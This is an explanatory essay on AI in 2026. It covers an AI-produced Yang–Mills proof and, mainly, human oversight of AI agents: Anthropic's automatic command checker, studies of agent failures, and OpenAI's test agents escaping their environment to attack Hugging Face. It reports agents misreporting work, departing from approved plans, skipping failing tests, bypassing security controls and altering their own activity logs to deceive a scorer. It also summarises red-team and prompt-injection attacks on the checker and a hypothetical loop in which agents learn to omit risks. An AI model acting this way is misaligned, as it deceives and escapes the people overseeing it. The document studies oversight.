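The mood was still mixed on 29 October, when leading mathematicians met at the Royal Society in London. Hindustan Times reports much excitement about AI's progress but also nostalgia for "the good old days of early 2026". Many of those present criticised AI companies for publishing nearly impenetrable papers and keeping other results secret. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a prominent Lean expert who has done much to promote formal, computer-checked proof, said in his talk that the companies were doing only one part of the job.

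### The Yang–Mills proof

They meant secrecy about another Millennium Prize problem, which concerns Yang–Mills theory. Physicists use this theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions match experiments extremely well. Mathematicians want a proof that the theory exists, meaning that they can define it rigorously without approximations. The prize also requires a proof that it has a "mass gap", which rules out particles without mass.

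On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved Yang–Mills existence. It released the model's output for two other results that day, but gave the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof only to a committee of five physicists. David Gross, a Nobel laureate, chose the other four members. *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (Троицкий вариант — Наука, 2026) names them as Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. The committee said that before releasing the proof it "would like to be convinced that it is correct". The Columbia University mathematician Peter Woit noted on his blog, in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), that OpenAI's own mathematical advisers had called for immediate release.

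On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied and published the Lean code, which runs to about a million lines. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that the physicists had checked whether the formal statement corresponded to the problem. They still withheld the written proof, which they said they "do not claim to fully understand". They had sensibly left the million lines to the computer and read the formal statement themselves, since only a person could judge whether it matched the problem.

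The dispute arose over that part. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit quotes the official description of the problem, under which "weak-existence (compactness)" does not count as a solution to the existence part unless other techniques establish properties of the limit. A compactness argument typically shows that some of a series of approximations approach a limit, but it may reveal little about the limit itself. Similarly, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on never settles as a whole, but one can pick out terms that settle at 0 or terms that settle at 1, so a limit exists in a weak sense. Woit argues that OpenAI proved only this weak kind of existence and that its claim to have solved part of the prize problem is therefore misleading.

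His objection could be correct even if every line of the Lean code is sound, because it concerns what the theorem means. Jaffe wrote the official description with the physicist Edward Witten, so the committee presumably knew about the exclusion. Witten called the proof a "very important milestone", but he thought it unlikely to change how physicists work and guessed that a proof of the mass gap was "pretty far off". He also said the proof built on a programme Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and that ten people like Balaban would have finished the job by the 1990s.

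About a month after OpenAI's announcement, the committee gave way to what it called "a good deal of controversy" and released the manuscript with its assessments, as Woit reports in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*. The members said they had delayed because they thought it their responsibility to check an unsolicited claim before distributing it. One of Woit's readers replied that OpenAI had already publicised the claim, so the delay had only prevented other people from testing it. Outsiders could have helped, since according to Woit, other groups had begun using AI agents to derive explanations from the code within hours of its release.

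The manuscript also covers quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force, and a theory that OpenAI presented as a completion of the Standard Model of particle physics. Woit calls the committee's assessments of this material "highly incomplete" and says the second theory has nothing to do with the Standard Model because it lacks the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass. He dismisses most of the manuscript as worthless, though he says he had only taken a quick look at it.

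## Developers and laboratory staff supervising AI agents

Lean could check a million lines of the Yang–Mills proof because someone had first written down exactly what the proof had to establish. A software developer can rarely be that exact when she gives work to an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps with little human direction. If she asks it to speed up a slow web page, it may spend hours reading files, changing code, running tests and installing other programs. Tests can show that the page loads faster, but she has to find out for herself whether the agent also changed something she wanted to keep.

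The usual safeguard has been to make the agent ask permission before acting. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, shows the developer a command and runs it only if she approves. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an automatic checker would take over reviewing commands for most subscribers, on the grounds that people did it badly.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the routine requests. Only the text on the screen had changed, so approving the command did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it.

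The checker examines each action before the agent takes it and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed at something outside the developer's own systems. It blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures give the following breakdown:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have added little as a second safeguard. They refused only six of the 116 commands that the checker missed, which would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their errors had been independent of the checker's, they would have refused about 16. Presumably some of the commands looked harmless, so both the testers and the checker missed them.

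Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the checker's rate stayed the same. Developers call this decline approval fatigue, meaning that people who have to approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since about five out of six testers approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few requests before it.

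Some of the decline may also have been a reasonable response to experience. Suppose a tester starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the agent is harmless and a 50% chance that one in 20 of its commands is dangerous. After 50 harmless requests, she should lower her estimate that the next one is dangerous from 2.5% to about 0.4%. If little is at stake, that could justify reading requests less closely, but it wouldn't justify approving a plainly dangerous command after reading it. Anthropic also doesn't report whether each tester saw the command at a random point in the session. If not, the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

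### How far to believe the company

Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product and had a commercial reason to want it. It reports that business customers who use the checker submit about 25% more code changes, because the agent no longer stops to ask.

The testers were not working on their own code. A developer who might have to spend the night restoring a deleted database has more reason to read a request than someone paid to complete a session, and she knows which files matter. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate for developers at work, though they would have to be more than six times as vigilant as the testers to match the checker.

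A more serious gap is that the experiment counted only dangerous commands, so a useless checker that blocked every command would have caught them all. Anthropic doesn't report how often its checker blocks safe commands. At one customer, the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions contained at least one block. This suggests that the checker doesn't constantly interrupt work, but it doesn't show how many of those blocks were correct.

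Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user did not explicitly ask for, compared with 2.4% of those with the checker. This evidence is weaker because users chose between the two arrangements, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and because an AI model graded the harm.

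Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack the system. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote attacks designed to get past the checker. The checker missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 720 times to hijack three Claude models with instructions hidden in places such as web pages, and never succeeded while the checker was on. Such attacks succeeded less than once in 1,000 attempts even without the checker, so this result is only weak evidence that the checker helped.

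Many developers had stopped approving commands before the checker was introduced, so for them it did not replace any human review. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests switched off, and almost half of active users had set rules that let the agent run practically any command.

### Commands and plans

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to run a single command. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading, but the approval rate alone is weak evidence of this. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

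When an agent presents a plan before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time, so they are evidently willing to say no. A plan is usually in ordinary language and arrives while the developer is still thinking about the task, so she can compare it with what she wants. A command tends to interrupt her while she is doing something else, and she has to work out what it would do. If she is willing to spend five minutes overseeing a task with one plan and 100 commands, she can spend all five minutes on the plan or three seconds on each command.

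But people can reject a plan without having found a mistake in it. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who supervise software agents, participants revised plans with the agent and suggested solutions before it started work. Some of the 39% is probably this kind of ordinary discussion, in which a person rejects a plan because they prefer another approach. Anthropic's experiment did not include a dangerous plan, so it can't show whether people would have noticed one.

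The contrast still suggests that an overseer's attention is most useful for answering a few questions about aims, and that routine commands can be left to a machine, provided the agent then follows the plan.

### Babysitting

Agents do not always keep to the plan. One Reddit user complained of approving plans and then finding that the agent had quietly done something else. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected many such complaints. They used an AI model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and found 4,367 in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user did not want. These posts described 6,623 failures:

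| Kind of failure | Share | Example from a user |
|---|---|---|
| **Wasting time or money, or stopping too soon** | 29.0% | Apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times |
| **Departing from instructions or the plan** | 26.8% | Did something other than the approved plan |
| **Misreporting** | 17.3% | Reported updating a file that it had not updated |
| **Misjudging its authority** | 15.7% | Rewrote a text when asked only for advice |
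| **Overconfidence, flattery and similar faults** | 6.8% | Agreed with all feedback |
| **Exposing information** | 2.5% | Revealed customers' names and reservation times |
| **Passing a check without doing the task** | 1.9% | Skipped the failing tests |

Anthropic designed its checker to stop destructive actions and leaks. These fall mostly under misjudged authority and exposed information, which together make up 18% of the complaints. The first three rows make up 73%, and a checker of this kind would let most of those failures through, because wasting an afternoon or reporting unfinished work as finished destroys nothing. (These are shares of complaints, not of harm. One leaked database can matter more than a hundred wasted afternoons.)

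Approving each command did not reliably prevent such failures either, since a developer can approve every command and still receive a false report at the end. But the approval requests let her follow the work as it happened. She might have noticed, for instance, that the agent was running the same test for the tenth time. Without the requests, she may not find out until she sees the finished result or the bill.

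Another user closely supervised most of an agent's actions and found that the job took several times longer than doing it without the agent.

Mittal and colleagues also questioned 73 experienced users of agents. Each read descriptions of five kinds of failure and rated how serious and how noticeable they were. The failures that users considered most serious were generally also those they considered hardest to notice. Bypassing a security control had the highest rating for seriousness, 4.24 out of 5, but only five of the 17 people who rated it reported having experienced it. Some of the other 12 may have experienced it without noticing.

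People who had experienced a kind of failure rated it as less serious than those who only thought it possible. They were also more willing to keep delegating, by 0.87 points on a five-point scale. This looks like the opposite of algorithm aversion. One explanation is that experienced users had found remedies. They more often proposed rewriting their instructions or checking the work themselves, whereas the others tended to suggest restricting the agent's permissions.

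Selection could produce the same result. Mittal and colleagues recruited people who used agents often, so anyone who had given up after a bad failure was unlikely to take part. The failures that people remember noticing may also have been the milder ones. Two participants described throwing away the agent's work, and one redid it by hand. Both rated the failure near the bottom of the scale, which suggests that heavy users come to see a good deal of repair work as normal.

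### A redesigned job for the overseer

Anthropic responds to inattentive overseers by asking them less often. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) would instead change what the overseer does. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user of an agent has to pursue her own goal while guarding against the agent's mistakes, and the agent produces more plans, reasoning and code than she can read. She gets used to approving, and because she does less of the work herself, she also loses the skill needed to judge it, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators.

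Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that Bainbridge's plants did not have, a potential feedback loop between overseers' fatigue and agents' training. Companies may train agents on users' approvals, and a tired user approves different things from an alert one. Suppose an agent can present a risky plan either in full or as a summary that leaves out the risk. An alert overseer asks about the omission and approves the summary less often than the full plan, but a tired one approves the summary more often because it is easier to read. Training on the tired overseer's decisions then teaches the agent to leave out risks. Mitchell and colleagues do not claim to have observed this loop.

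The evidence for the rest of their argument is uneven. Anthropic's testers did get worse as the number of requests grew, but Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for lasting loss of skill comes largely from research on people who use AI to do a task, including studies of "cognitive surrender" and an experiment on essay writing. Overseeing an agent may have similar effects, but a developer who reviews code all day is also practising a skill.

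They propose a long list of changes. At important moments, the software would make the overseer record her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or ask her what evidence would change her mind. The agent would finish a logical unit of work before showing its changes, so that she could see how they fit together. Employers would enforce breaks, rotate staff between tasks, have them regularly work without AI and stop rewarding them for how much they produce. Nobody would give an approval that benefits them.

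Such friction is bearable only if it is rare. If each of 50 requests in a session came with a question that took 30 seconds to answer, the session would take 25 minutes longer. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. Separating the roles would require a second person, so a developer who works alone could not do it.

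Perhaps their most useful proposal is to plant known errors in the agent's work and see whether the overseer catches them. Anthropic's experiment did this once with each tester. Doing it regularly would give overseers a reason to keep reading and show employers who needed a rest. But it takes many planted errors to tell two people apart. Someone who catches 17% of them has about a 2% chance of missing all of the first 20, and someone who catches 5% has about a 36% chance. The scores would also be a record of each employee's lapses, much like the system that worried the paper-mill operators Zuboff studied. Mitchell and colleagues recognise that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data for other purposes.

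One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives users something to read, whereas an agent acts, so users have to follow a plan while the agent carries it out. The experienced users whom Mittal and colleagues questioned thought failures were easier to notice than other people did. This gives the objection some support, but these users could judge only from the failures they had noticed.

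Anthropic and its critics disagree less than the titles of their publications suggest. Mitchell and colleagues also want machines to check whatever doesn't need human judgement, and Anthropic still advises developers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. They disagree about how developers stay able to do that review. If machines check everything else, a developer will review only the hardest cases, without having followed the work that led to them.

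*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes a position between them. It accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long task, and recommends that they make decisions at set points that depend on how risky and reversible the action is. It would let companies relax these requirements as an agent proves reliable, so that its autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". Anthropic's experiment does not quite meet that standard, because it shows that the checker is better than a distracted person at stopping dangerous commands, not that the agent seldom attempts them.

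*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends judging oversight by how many errors people detect, how well they intervene and how much mental effort it takes, instead of by whether there is an approval button. The approval button in Anthropic's experiment did very badly on the first measure, as testers let through 86% of dangerous commands. The automatic checker lets through about 11%, so agents would have to attempt roughly eight times as many dangerous commands before more got through than under manual approval. That is a large margin, but the amount of work agents do is growing rapidly.

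### "An army of Claudes"

Anthropic's staff have gone further than most in handing work to agents, and in October 2026 the company published a study of how its staff work with them. The study drew on internal data and 17 interviews, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. At that ratio, an employee who did nothing but check agents' work would have at most ten minutes for each hour of it.

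Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that "meta-work", meaning setting up, directing and supervising AI, rose from 10% of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. These percentages don't measure how much working time staff spent managing agents. Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026) reports that 20% of employees in an April survey said their work had shifted from doing tasks to "managing Claudes". Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would take more than half a working day each week. TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* adds that time in meetings had risen by 20% and that engineers described themselves as leaders and managers of agents.

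Agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. Halving that wait would shorten an average session by 40%, while doubling the agent's speed would shorten it by only 10%. Such a company would gain much more from faster overseers than from faster agents, and the easiest way for overseers to speed up is to check less.

One engineer told the researchers about facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". Infobae reports that the work was compared to looking after several children at once. The complaint is about workload, like that of Zuboff's bill collectors, and would remain even if the agents never made a mistake.

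Another employee was distressed for different reasons. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic employee's quote shows AI work has turned into a blur* repeats a remark that the company had published. On good days, this person felt that nothing they did mattered, because everything was "automated and better and faster" than they would ever be. On bad days, everything broke, and they realised they had "no idea" what they had "been up to anymore". On the bad days they clearly felt a loss of control, while the good days sound more like the experience of the mathematicians who had lost the part of their work they cared about. A more reliable agent would give this person fewer bad days, but they would feel more often that their work didn't matter.

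In a 2025 study by Anthropic, staff said they used Claude in 60% of their work and that it made them about 50% more productive, and some wondered whether they would automate themselves out of a job. New recruits now have some reason to worry, since NDTV reports that junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of the company's technical hires, although the total grew. If Mitchell and colleagues are right about skill, this affects oversight as well as employment, because today's senior reviewers learned to judge code by writing it in junior jobs.

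All of this comes from a company's account of its own employees, who build the product they describe. The interviews show that some people who understand agents unusually well have these feelings, but not how many do.

### Twelve days at OpenAI

Anthropic's engineers at least knew that their agents wanted something. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of cybersecurity problems broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the online repository for AI models and data where Mitchell and Ghosh work. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the dates from OpenAI's investigation:

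| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| **8 July** | The main part of the attack began |
| **11–13 July** | The attack reached its peak |
| **16 July** | Hugging Face disclosed it |
| **17 July** | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| **19 July** | One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert |
| **20 July** | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible |
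| **21 July** | OpenAI said so publicly |

OpenAI therefore learned what its agents had done 12 days after the main attack began and a week after it peaked. On 17 July its staff were worried that OpenAI might be a victim of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts from a talk OpenAI gave in August how the company found out that it was responsible. After an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke its login credentials and learned that they no longer worked.

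Supervision failed in this case before anyone could become complacent about a warning. The monitoring systems did not alert the researchers running the test, so they had no request to approve and, unlike Petrov and the Patriot crews, no warning to judge. Their calm was therefore no evidence that things were going well.

METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that examined the events at OpenAI's request, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and that about 700 agents had joined the attack. More diligent reading would not have been enough, since one person spending 30 seconds on each message would have needed more than 14 working weeks to read them all. But staff could have seen that something was wrong without reading every message, because OpenAI had not authorised the agents to use that channel. OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early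 signals could have led it to respond sooner.

The agents had also tried to alter records of their own activity, mainly to deceive the program that scored their answers. An overseer who relied on those records would have had no independent check on the agents. Hugging Face had records that belonged to a separate organisation, and it announced the attack four days before OpenAI knew whose agents were behind it.

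### Fear, judgement and interest

OpenAI responded by monitoring its agents' written reasoning, tools and actions more closely and by isolating its test systems better. These measures address the faults its report identified, so they would have been sensible whether or not anyone there was frightened. The company also had a reputation to repair. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting outside investigators, and METR called the access it received an excellent precedent. But OpenAI limited their review to the events of 7 to 13 July, which left out the week in which its own staff failed to notice. Its report also omitted the company's exact instructions to the agents, so readers could not judge how far they had encouraged the attack.

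The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic wants the world to have a way to pause AI development, and that the company names human review of code as the new bottleneck in its own work. Fear of losing control might well lead people to ask for a pause, but so might self-interest, since a company near the front of the field would keep its place if everyone stopped at once. Readers can't tell these motives apart from a public statement, and the anonymous employee's remark about having "no idea what I've been up to anymore" is better evidence of what it feels like to work there.

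Meanwhile, the agents are getting more freedom. On 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that from the following week the automatic checker would replace approval requests by default in most of its Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team subscribers. It noted that its published data came only from Claude Code. Many users of the other apps are not programmers and may be even less able than the 1,053 testers to recognise a dangerous command. That is a good reason not to depend on their approval, but it also means fewer of them will notice when the checker lets one through.
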